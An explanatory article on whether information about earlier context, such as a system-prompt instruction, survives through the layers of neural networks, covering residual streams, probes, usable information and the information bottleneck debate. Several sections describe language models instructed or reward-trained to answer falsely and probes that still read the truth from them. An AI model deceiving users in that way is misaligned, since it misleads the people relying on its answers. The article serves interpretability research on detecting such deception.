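# Does Information About Earlier Context Survive Through the Layers of a Neural Network?

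## What it means for a layer to keep information

A deep neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Researchers disagree about what happens to the input along the way. Some think a network discards whatever its output does not require, so that the last layers hold little besides the answer. Others think most of the input remains in the numbers through the last layer, in some form. The question applies to any deep network, but it matters in practice for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Several methods for finding information that a model represents but that does not appear in its output can work only if that information is still present in its layers.

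A system prompt, text placed before a conversation to set how the model should behave, can instruct a model to answer falsely. If the user then asks whether Tokyo is in Japan, a model that follows the instruction answers "False". In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, judged simple factual statements. It was right about 97% of the time under a neutral prompt, and about 10% of the time under a prompt that began "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive".

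Suppose we take the model's vector near its last layer, just before it answers, and ask whether the vector still shows the instruction to answer falsely, and whether it still shows that Tokyo is in Japan. "Still shows" can mean that the information is present, so that an ideal observer with unlimited computing power could work it out from the vector. It can mean that some limited kind of decoder can read it. Or it can mean that the model uses it, so that removing it would change what the model does. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

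### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model keeps a vector at each token's position in the sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. The starting vector, or embedding, depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. Each layer then updates the vector at every position. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer.

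In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the old vector. It computes an update and adds it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. Substituting the same equation for $h_{\ell-1}$, and so on down to the embedding $h_0$, gives

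$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The state after layer 30 is the embedding plus thirty updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Each $F_\ell$ has two parts. An attention step first adds its result to the stream, and a feed-forward step then works on the updated stream. The equations omit a normalisation that rescales the vector before each part reads it.

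The embedding is a term in the sum that makes up the state at layer 32, but that doesn't guarantee its information is still there. The state contains only the total, and a later update can cancel an earlier term.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the state at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the model's prediction of the next token. For the Tokyo question, the model therefore predicts the word "False" from a single vector, the last-layer state at the last position before the answer.

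### Two routes to a late layer

The feed-forward step handles each position on its own. Only attention moves anything between positions. At each layer an attention head computes a query from the state at position $i$, and a key and a value from the state at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $A_{ij}$ on that position, with the weights adding up to one. The head then adds to position $i$ the update

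$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V h_j,$$

in which $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal: a position receives nothing from text that comes after it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the same condition in its account of the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the heads of layer $\ell$ read the states that layer $\ell-1$ produced, at the current position and all the preceding ones. They do not reach back to the original embeddings.

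The instruction to answer falsely can persist to a late layer in the running sum at the positions of the system prompt's tokens. A head at some layer can also copy it to a later position. Both can happen, as when the instruction stays at its original position for twenty layers and reaches the last position only at layer 21. But a head can copy only what earlier positions hold at its own depth, so if they had all lost the instruction by layer 20, no head at layer 21 could copy it from them. What the last layer writes at an earlier position can't reach later ones, because no attention step follows.

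The states at the system prompt's positions cannot contain anything about the user's question, which comes later. An experimenter who examines only the last position and finds no trace of the instruction has not shown that the model has lost it, because an earlier position may hold it in the same layer.

### Counting bits

Information theory gives the first of the three senses, presence, an exact form. The entropy of a variable $X$, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures how uncertain its value is. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the part of that uncertainty which knowing $Y$ removes:

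$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

Let $X$ be a bit that records whether the system prompt asks for false answers, and suppose that half of all prompts do, so the entropy of $X$ is one bit. A hidden state from which $X$ can always be read carries one bit of information about it, and a state unrelated to $X$ carries none. A state that gives the correct value 90% of the time, whether $X$ is 0 or 1, carries about 0.53 bits.

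The data processing inequality limits what can happen to this quantity. As Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, state it, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. Processing can destroy information about $X$ but cannot add any. Write $H_\ell$ for the whole set of hidden states after layer $\ell$, at all positions together. The model computes $H_\ell$ from $H_{\ell-1}$ and nothing else, so for any fact $X$ about the prompt

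$$I(X;H_\ell) \le I(X;H_{\ell-1}).$$

Later layers cannot recover information that the full set of states has lost by layer 10. A layer loses no information if it is injective, meaning that it always maps different inputs to different outputs.

A single position is under no such constraint. Its state after layer $\ell$ depends on its own previous state and, through attention, on the states of its neighbours to the left. The inequality therefore bounds it only by what all those positions held together:

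$$I(X;h_\ell^i) \le I(X;h_{\ell-1}^1,\dots,h_{\ell-1}^i).$$

Information at a single position can increase from layer to layer. In many chat formats, the last token before an answer is the same piece of formatting in every conversation, so its embedding carries zero bits about the system prompt. A few layers later, the state at that position may carry the whole bit, which was in the network from the start, at another position.

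Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found a recovery of this kind in a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Their estimate of how much information a position's state carried about its own input token fell through the lower layers and rose again in the top two. They pointed out that this information could not rise for a layer as a whole, and inferred that the increase came from other tokens in the context. They also noted that a token's state in a language model is used both to make the prediction at its own position and to build representations at other positions. This complicates the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps what predicts the output and discards the rest, because a detail that doesn't help predict the next token may still help predict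 a later one.

### What a limited decoder can read

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to show why this is a problem. Anyone with the public key and enough computation can recover the plain text from an encrypted message, so the two carry the same Shannon information about any subject. But someone who can read English and cannot break the cipher learns a good deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted message.

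Their remedy is to state in advance which predictors the reader may use. Call that family $\mathcal V$. For each $f$ in the family, $f[x]$ is the probability distribution over $Y$ that $f$ produces on seeing $x$, and $f[\varnothing]$ is the one it produces on seeing nothing. The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big] - \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

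The first term is the smallest average error, measured in log-probability, that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ achieves without $X$, and the second is the smallest achieved with $X$. Their difference is ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function. With a smaller $\mathcal V$, computation can increase the difference, as decryption does, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

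For hidden states, the usual choice of $\mathcal V$ is the linear probe, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the state's entries into a probability. The experimenter trains it on states with known labels and tests it on others, without altering the network. Alain and Bengio fitted such probes at every layer of image classifiers and found that the deeper probes did better, even though information about the class cannot grow with depth. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Since the network had not yet been trained on digits, its layers had only rearranged what the pixels contained into a form that a linear classifier could separate.

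The effect is larger in a trained network, but harder to interpret. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the image. The number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 between those blocks, so the later probes had more inputs. Even among the six blocks with 1,024 channels each, the error fell from 77% to 51%.

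### Two bits and an XOR

A worked example shows how information can be fully present even when a linear probe cannot recover it. Let $d$ be 1 if the instruction is to answer falsely and 0 if it is to answer truthfully. Let $t$ be 1 if the statement is true. A hidden state with two coordinates, $(d, t)$, stores both bits separately, so a linear probe can recover $t$ from the second coordinate alone.

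Now let a layer add $d - 2dt$ to the second coordinate. That coordinate becomes $a = d \oplus t$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. This is also the answer an obedient model should give, with 1 meaning "True".

| Instruction $d$ | Truth $t$ | Answer $a = d \oplus t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (truthful) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (truthful) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (false) | 0 | 1 |
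| 1 (false) | 1 | 0 |

The state is now $(d, a)$. It has lost no information, because $t = d \oplus a$ can be computed from the two coordinates. But a linear probe for $t$ needs weights $w_d$, $w_a$ and a constant $c$ such that $w_d d + w_a a + c$ is positive when $t = 1$ and negative when $t = 0$. The two rows with $t = 1$ require $w_a + c > 0$ and $w_d + c > 0$, which add up to $w_d + w_a + 2c > 0$. The two rows with $t = 0$ require $c < 0$ and $w_d + w_a + c < 0$, which add up to $w_d + w_a + 2c < 0$. No choice of $w_d$, $w_a$ and $c$ satisfies both. A linear boundary can classify at most three of the four rows correctly. If the rows are equally likely, a logistic probe can do no better than predict a probability of one half for every row. The mutual information between the state and $t$ is then one bit, but the information usable by the probe is zero.

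A further layer can restore the usable information from zero back to one bit. Its feed-forward step can compute $|d - a|$, which equals $t$, and write it to a spare coordinate. The Shannon information stays at one bit throughout.

Real experiments have the same structure. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of instruction, with the instructed answer as its target. Within one type $d$ is constant, so the answer is either always the truth or always its opposite, and the XOR is an obstacle only when one probe has to read the truth under both types. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, and the model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The truth in this game is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, so a linear probe could not read it from a final state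 that held only those two features. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward until it answered every rival falsely, then fitted a linear probe on both kinds of conversation. At the last layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on conversations with rivals. (AUROC measures how well a detector ranks positives above negatives; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The state must therefore hold the truth in some form besides the role and answer, possibly just a copy of the bit from the prompt.

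In a variant of the game, the model can't simply copy the bit. It has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a rule whose direction varies, which is again an XOR. A probe on an instructed Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 in this variant, then rose to 1.000. In the original game, where the bit is given outright, a probe could already read it at layer 4. The late rise looks like computation creating usable information, but the probe read a single position, so attention may have moved some of that information there from other positions.

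### Lenses and reconstruction

A more powerful probe would solve the XOR, but Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible probe may itself compute the property from whatever the state contains, so its success does not show that the network had computed it. One check they describe is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how accurate it still is.

Other methods need no labels. The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate state, skipping the later layers, to get the token the model would predict if it stopped there. It often fails because the same feature can have a different form at different layers. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of two language models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, it often returned the input token instead of a plausible continuation. Their tuned lens first applies a learned correction to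 the state, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, with one matrix and one offset per layer, which they fit so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Because of this training target, the tuned lens can miss information that is in the state but not reflected in the final output. For example, if a model is about to say that Tokyo is not in Japan, the tuned lens should show "False" near the last layer, whether or not the state still contains the correct answer.

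In reconstruction, a decoder tries to rebuild the whole input from the hidden state. Success shows that the hidden state contains the information, provided that the decoder isn't merely guessing from what inputs usually look like. Failure may mean that the information is gone or only that the decoder couldn't extract it. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used linear decoders to rebuild what each layer of nine image networks had received from the layer below. In seven of the networks, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly all at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, excluding layers that only mix channels at a single point. Larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds and describe the measure as closer to usable information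 than to Shannon information.

### Whether the model uses it

None of these methods shows that a piece of information affects the output, because a state can carry information that no later component uses. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. The most common is patching, in which the experimenter copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In the Tokyo case, the experimenter would run the model with an honest system prompt and again with the dishonest one, copy a state from the honest run into the same place in the dishonest run, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to "True", the difference between the two states at that place matters to the answer. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports experiments that patch activations from an honest run into a lying one.

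If the answer does not change, we can conclude less, because the other positions in the dishonest run still hold the original instruction and later attention heads can retrieve it from there. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that unchanged behaviour after erasing a probe's direction from a state does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may have relied on a redundant copy.

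Even so, such tests have found that a probe's accuracy at a layer can be a poor guide to how much the model uses the information there. Jayabahu took the direction the perfect probe had found in the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B and added it to the model's states. At the layers and strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, found something similar for instructions. In 14 models, a linear probe could tell which of five kinds of system prompt was active (a persona, a safety rule, a format and so on) with at least 85% accuracy at every layer, where chance was 21%. They then replaced the activations at selected layers with those from a run without a system prompt. In 13 of the 14 models, the output changed more when they did this at the five layers the prompt had altered most than at the five it had altered least. The test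 covered ten coding queries per model and measured only how much of the output looked like code.

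## Mutual-information studies and the information bottleneck dispute

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning is the best-known argument that a trained network discards most of its input. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, an image has thousands of dimensions and its label has very few, so a practical method should first summarise the input and then predict the label from the summary. The theory adds a measure of how good a summary is.

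Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $T$ the activity of all the neurons in one layer. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed that the best summary minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

Each bit that $T$ keeps about the input adds one point to its score, and each bit that it keeps about the label subtracts $\beta$ points, so lower scores are better. Suppose that the input $X$ is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, which takes 12 bits to specify, and that half of the patterns have one label and half have another. A layer that keeps the whole pattern scores $12-\beta$, a layer that keeps only the label scores $1-\beta$, and a layer that keeps nothing scores 0. When $\beta$ is above 1, the layer that keeps only the label and discards the other 11 bits has the lowest score.

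*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied this objective to the layers of a network. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it. In their view, information about the input decreases with depth, and in a good network most of what is lost is irrelevant to the label.

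Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that a network should compress because its training data is limited, even though a layer that keeps everything predicts the label just as well. They cite bounds in which the sampling error of $I(T;Y)$, measured on $n$ examples, is of order $K|\mathcal Y|/\sqrt n$. Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of labels and $K$ is the effective number of distinct values of $T$, roughly $2^{I(X;T)}$. Every extra bit that a layer keeps about the input doubles $K$, and the network then needs four times as many examples to keep the error term the same. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training data. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the bound describes the worst case. A network that keeps too many bits loses a guarantee but may still generalise well.

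### A small network and its information plane

Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tried to observe the compression as it happened in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, each with one of two labels. The network had five hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Each hidden neuron computed a weighted sum of its inputs and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1.

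To measure information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bins the neurons of a layer fell into for each input pattern. From these counts they computed $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y)$ for every layer throughout training. They plotted $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. In this plot, called the information plane, each layer is a point that moves during training.

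The points first rose quickly as the layers gained information about the label, then drifted left over a much longer period as the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took this to mean that training consists of a short fitting phase and a long compression phase, and that the compression explains why deep networks generalise. They attributed the compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

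Early in training, most batches change the weights in similar ways, so the average adjustment is large compared with its variation from batch to batch. Later the variation exceeds the average, and the weights move more randomly. The argument was that this random movement spreads the weights as widely as a low training error permits, and should therefore also maximise $H(X\mid T)$, the uncertainty about the input that remains once $T$ is known. Because $H(X)$ is fixed, $I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T)$ must then fall.

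### Why the true value does not move

The networks in these experiments are deterministic: the same input always produces the same activity. If no two of the 4,096 patterns produce exactly the same activity in a layer, then the activity identifies the pattern, $H(X\mid T)$ is zero, and

$$I(X;T) = H(X) = \log_2 4096 = 12 \text{ bits}.$$

With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the mapping is injective for all weights except a set of measure zero. The true mutual information between the input and every layer is therefore 12 bits throughout training. This includes the layer with three neurons, because three real numbers can encode the input pattern in their later decimal places.

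The problem is worse for continuous inputs, because a neuron's exact output can carry infinite information about them. Suppose we record the output only to the nearest multiple of a small width $\delta$. If the output has a smooth density with differential entropy $h(T)$, the record contains about $h(T)-\log_2\delta$ bits. Each halving of $\delta$ adds one bit about the input, so the total grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 0. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a theorem that establishes this for tanh and several other common functions.

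So a curve that falls from, say, 10 bits to 6 shows the mutual information between the input and a coarser version of the activity, which the experimenter made by binning it or adding random noise, not the mutual information of the network as it runs. Computers also round numbers, but far more finely, since a 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, compared with 30 bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, recomputed the information plane with bins as fine as the machine's precision. The information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. Only the highest and smallest layers lost any, near the end of training, when many tanh outputs had come so close to 1 or −1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

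Adding noise also makes the measured information depend on how the weights are scaled, as Saxe and colleagues show with a network of two weights, $\hat y = w_2 w_1 X$. Dividing $w_1$ by 10 and multiplying $w_2$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the two versions generalise identically. If $X$ is a standard Gaussian variable and the noise added to the hidden activity $w_1X$ has variance 1, the measured information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+w_1^2)$. With $w_1=3$, this is 1.66 bits before the rescaling and 0.06 bits after it.

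### One neuron in thirty bins

The same researchers explain the compression phase with a single neuron. Its input is a standard Gaussian variable, its output is $h=\tanh(wX)$, and $T$ is the number of the bin that $h$ falls into, out of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Since the input determines the bin, the measured information is the entropy of the bin number,

$$I(X;T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{30} p_i \log_2 p_i ,$$

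where $p_i$ is the probability of bin $i$. The top bin starts at $14/15$, and tanh reaches that value when its argument is 1.68. Every input with $|wX|>1.68$ therefore lands in one of the two end bins.

The table gives the result for five weights. The last column is for a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $wX$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. That column uses bins of the same width, and as many of them as the outputs need.

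| Weight $w$ | Tanh outputs in the two end bins | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.0 bits | 8.5 bits |

At a weight of 1, the tanh outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the measured information is close to its maximum of $\log_2 30 = 4.9$ bits. At a weight of 1,000, almost every output is in the top or bottom bin, so the measured information is little more than the one bit needed to give the sign of the input. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero at any weight, but the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows.

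Weights normally start small and grow during training. They have to grow because tanh is nearly linear around zero, and a network that stays there can compute only linear functions. A tanh network therefore moves down the table as it learns, and its measured information rises and then falls. The neuron loses no information, however, because its exact output $h$ determines the input, $\tanh^{-1}(h)/w$. ReLU does lose information, because it sends every negative input to zero, yet its measured information never falls.

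### Testing the claims

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 plot with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. Information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and did not fall again. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where they estimated information by adding Gaussian noise. A function that flattens at both ends more gently than tanh gave modest compression, and a smoothed version of ReLU gave none. Without changing the tanh network or its training, they also spaced the bins evenly in the neuron's input instead of its output, which makes the bins narrower near −1 and 1. The compression disappeared from most layers.

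To test whether compression is linked to generalisation, they used linear networks, for which they could calculate exactly both the information (with noise of a fixed size) and the error on new data. One network generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. They also trained a tanh network on only 30% of the data, and it compressed strongly but still overfitted.

Compression also did not require the noise of gradient descent. When the researchers computed each weight update from the entire training set, which removes the randomness, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The researchers also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The random wandering of the weights describes how they would differ between training runs, whereas $H(X\mid T)$ measures uncertainty about the input for one fixed set of weights, so more variation in the weights does not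 in general increase $H(X\mid T)$.

One of their experiments supports a weaker form of the theory. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered to the task and 70 that did not. Measured information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the input as a whole showed no compression. The fall happened while the network was fitting the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. A network can therefore weaken particular details without reducing the measured total. This does not show that the details were erased, because the measurement assumed added noise, and a detail that is small compared with the noise counts as lost even if the exact activity still contains it.

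According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded in the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper that "the authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU, but another group, using its own estimator, found compression in the example.

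In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) traced part of the disagreement to how activity was binned in ReLU networks. Saxe and colleagues had set the range of the bins by the largest activity anywhere in the network at any time in training. The largest activity can differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and over training, so at times all of a layer's activity fell into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for every layer at every stage of training, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activity values. In a second method, they scaled the added noise to the largest activity in the layer.

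With these estimators, some ReLU networks did compress. The researchers trained 50 copies that differed only in their random starting weights. In some, information about the input fell and then rose, in some it only rose, and in some it hardly changed. Averaged over all 50, the changes mostly cancelled out. Several other activation functions that do not flatten at both ends produced compression even on average. ReLU networks also compressed on average when the researchers penalised large weights, a common remedy for overfitting. Only compression in the output layer was associated with better generalisation accuracy. One would expect this in the output layer, because a network that is confident and correct gives nearly the same output for every member of a class.

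By 2020 the literature was divided. Of the 20 studies Geiger tabulated, six had observed compression, five had not and nine had mixed results. One of the five was by Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi, who calculated the information for infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, an approach that also appears in Shwartz Ziv (2022). Geiger argued that studies with different estimators plot different quantities under the same axis labels, so many of their results do not actually contradict each other. The estimators are all sensitive to geometry, and their values fall when the activity patterns shrink or cluster relative to the size of the bins or the noise. Geiger also judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it.

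### Noise and rounding inside the network

If the bins and the noise belong only to the analysis, one remedy is to make them part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues did this with noise. In their networks each hidden layer computes

$$T_\ell = f_\ell(T_{\ell-1}) + Z_\ell ,$$

where $Z_\ell$ is fresh Gaussian noise that passes on to the next layer with everything else. The mutual information is now finite, it really belongs to the network, and it cannot increase from layer to layer. Modest noise hardly affects performance. On MNIST a network without noise made 50 errors on the validation set, and one with a noise level of 0.1 made 51. At a level of 0.5 it made about 2,200.

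Compression occurs in this setting, but only in some networks. Goldfeld and colleagues explain it by comparing a layer to a noisy communication channel. The layer maps each input to a point, noise blurs the point, and the mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of points or clusters that remain distinguishable. As training proceeds, the points for inputs with the same label move closer together until they blur into one another. Changes in mutual information tracked the degree of clustering, both in networks that compressed and in those that did not. The clusters were tighter in deeper layers.

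They then found that inputs of the same class also cluster in ordinary networks without noise, and that the old binned estimate measures this clustering. The 2017 plots had therefore recorded a real change in how the points were arranged, not a loss of information. Clustering still matters for a reader with limited precision, because someone who rounds to three decimal places can't distinguish two inputs whose activity differs only in the sixth, even though an ideal observer could.

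Lorenzen and colleagues built the rounding into the network instead. In their quantised networks, each neuron's output is rounded to one of $2^8=256$ levels, both during and after training, and the next layer receives only the rounded value. Each layer therefore has a finite number of possible states, so the mutual information can be computed exactly by counting them. They trained 50 networks of each type on the original task with 12 binary digits.

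With tanh, information about the input fell during training in the output layer and the last hidden layer but stayed almost constant in the others. With ReLU, it fell only in the output layer. The researchers concluded that the original result was not an artefact of binning, but that the critics were right that some networks do not compress. Both conclusions fit the single-neuron example. In a quantised tanh network, two inputs that push a neuron to its highest level are identical to all later layers, so saturation destroys information that an exact network would still hold in later decimal places. When the same researchers varied the number of bins for an ordinary network, the results changed a good deal, so binned estimates remain unreliable for networks that do not round so coarsely.

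Their other experiments suggest that such losses occur only in very small networks. They trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons on MNIST. It showed small compression phases, but its accuracy reached only about 90% because every digit had to pass through two neurons. Wider networks reached more than 95% accuracy and kept the information at its maximum in every layer except the last, even with 8-bit outputs. With 32-bit outputs, even the small network for the 12-digit task lost almost no information between layers.

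### How much data an estimate needs

Even when the mutual information in a network is finite, it must still be estimated from examples. With $n$ examples, an estimate from binned activations cannot exceed $\log_2 n$ bits. For the 10,000 test images of MNIST, this limit is 13.3 bits, and estimates for wide layers reach it because each image falls into its own bin. Such an estimate shows that the layer separates those 10,000 images, but it does not measure how much information the layer contains about images in general.

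Goldfeld and colleagues proved that, for noisy networks, the number of samples needed to estimate the relevant entropy well grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. To guarantee an error within a tenth of the scale of one plot, they would have needed four billion samples. They used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. Layers in this line of work often have ten neurons or fewer, whereas a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries at every position.

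Researchers who work with larger networks therefore often settle for a lower bound. They train a decoder $q$ that assigns a probability $q(x\mid t)$ to each possible input $x$ given the activity $t$, and use the inequality

$$I(X;T) \ge H(X) + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 q(x\mid t)\big].$$

The two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. Otherwise the bound falls short by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. The bound may therefore drop from one layer to the next simply because the later layer's contents are harder to decode, as they were for the linear probe in the XOR example. This caveat applies to Darlow and Storkey's study of a residual image network, which used a bound of this type.

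### Language models as lossy compression

Researchers have since returned to the theory in work on language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Is Forgetting* that training a language model amounts to lossy compression that retains only what helps the model predict text. Estimating mutual information in such models by ordinary binning would take far too much memory. Voita and colleagues had already replaced bins with clusters for their estimates on single tokens, but clustering every layer at many stages of training takes a lot of computation.

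Conklin and colleagues use a softer kind of bin. They rescale each hidden state to length one, so that only its direction remains, and compare it with 100 random directions. Instead of assigning the state to the nearest one, they give each of the 100 a weight that increases with its similarity to the state, with the weights adding up to one. Averaging the weights over many tokens gives a probability distribution for each layer. The entropy of that distribution, divided by its maximum of $\log 100$ and averaged over all layers, is their measure $\mathcal H(Z)$ for the whole model. To obtain the information about some property $X$ of the input, they compute the same entropy separately for each value of $X$ and subtract the average:

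$$I(X;Z) = \mathcal H(Z) - \sum_x p(x)\,\mathcal H(Z\mid X=x).$$

In principle $X$ should be the entire preceding text, but most long passages occur only once in any sample, so there is nothing to average over. The researchers instead use the current token alone or the last two, three or four tokens. They shorten the text that follows in the same way to estimate $I(Y;Z)$. Four-token sequences are already so rare that estimates based on them are noisy. The main results use 10,000 samples of web text, each up to 512 tokens long.

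They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of open models with published versions saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose first. Information about the input then slowly fell, starting roughly when the model's prediction error levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase and then oscillated without compressing much. In another family, Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training, which the researchers attribute to its much smaller training set.

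They also compared finished models from several developers and found that they lie close together near the line $I(X;Z)=I(Y;Z)$, where the amount of information about the input equals the amount about the following text. They use this line as the limit of optimal compression, but acknowledge that it is looser than the true information bottleneck limit, which they could not compute for large vocabularies. Average performance on six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ for single tokens across 47 models, and of 0.76 with the amount of information about which of two answers people preferred.

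Conklin and colleagues state that they estimate entropy relative to a particular sample of text, which is useful for comparing models on the same sample, and not the entropy of a model's true distribution of states. They also point out that the method ignores the length of the vectors. The two phases still appeared when they halved the number of reference directions, although the values changed, and when they switched to other datasets.

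The back-off is a more serious limitation than any of these caveats for studying whether earlier context survives. If a system prompt 300 tokens back contains an instruction to answer falsely, $X$ does not include that instruction when it covers only the last one to four tokens. A model could retain the instruction perfectly or lose it completely without directly changing the amount of information about the input that the study reports.

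The measure can fall because a model carries more context. Information about the current token is high when all the states for a word such as "bank" point in similar directions. If the model learns to represent a river bank and a savings bank differently, the states for that word spread out, $\mathcal H(Z\mid X=x)$ rises, and the token-level information falls unless the overall entropy rises as much. The study's results are compatible with this. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a larger share of the measured information was about the token itself, and a smaller share was about the neighbouring tokens, than in the larger models. Some of the entropy remains unexplained even when the last four tokens are known, and the researchers attribute it to the rest of the context. Context could plausibly explain part of it, but the soft weighting also adds entropy unrelated to context, because it spreads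 even a single state over several reference directions.

### Depth is a separate question from training time

The disputed compression phase is a change over training, in which a layer comes to contain less information about the input after thousands of rounds than it did after a hundred. Whether this happens does not determine whether information survives from layer 5 to layer 30 in a network with fixed weights. A layer could lose information during training while every later layer passes on all that remains. A network could also lose a great deal of information between its layers throughout training without going through a compression phase.

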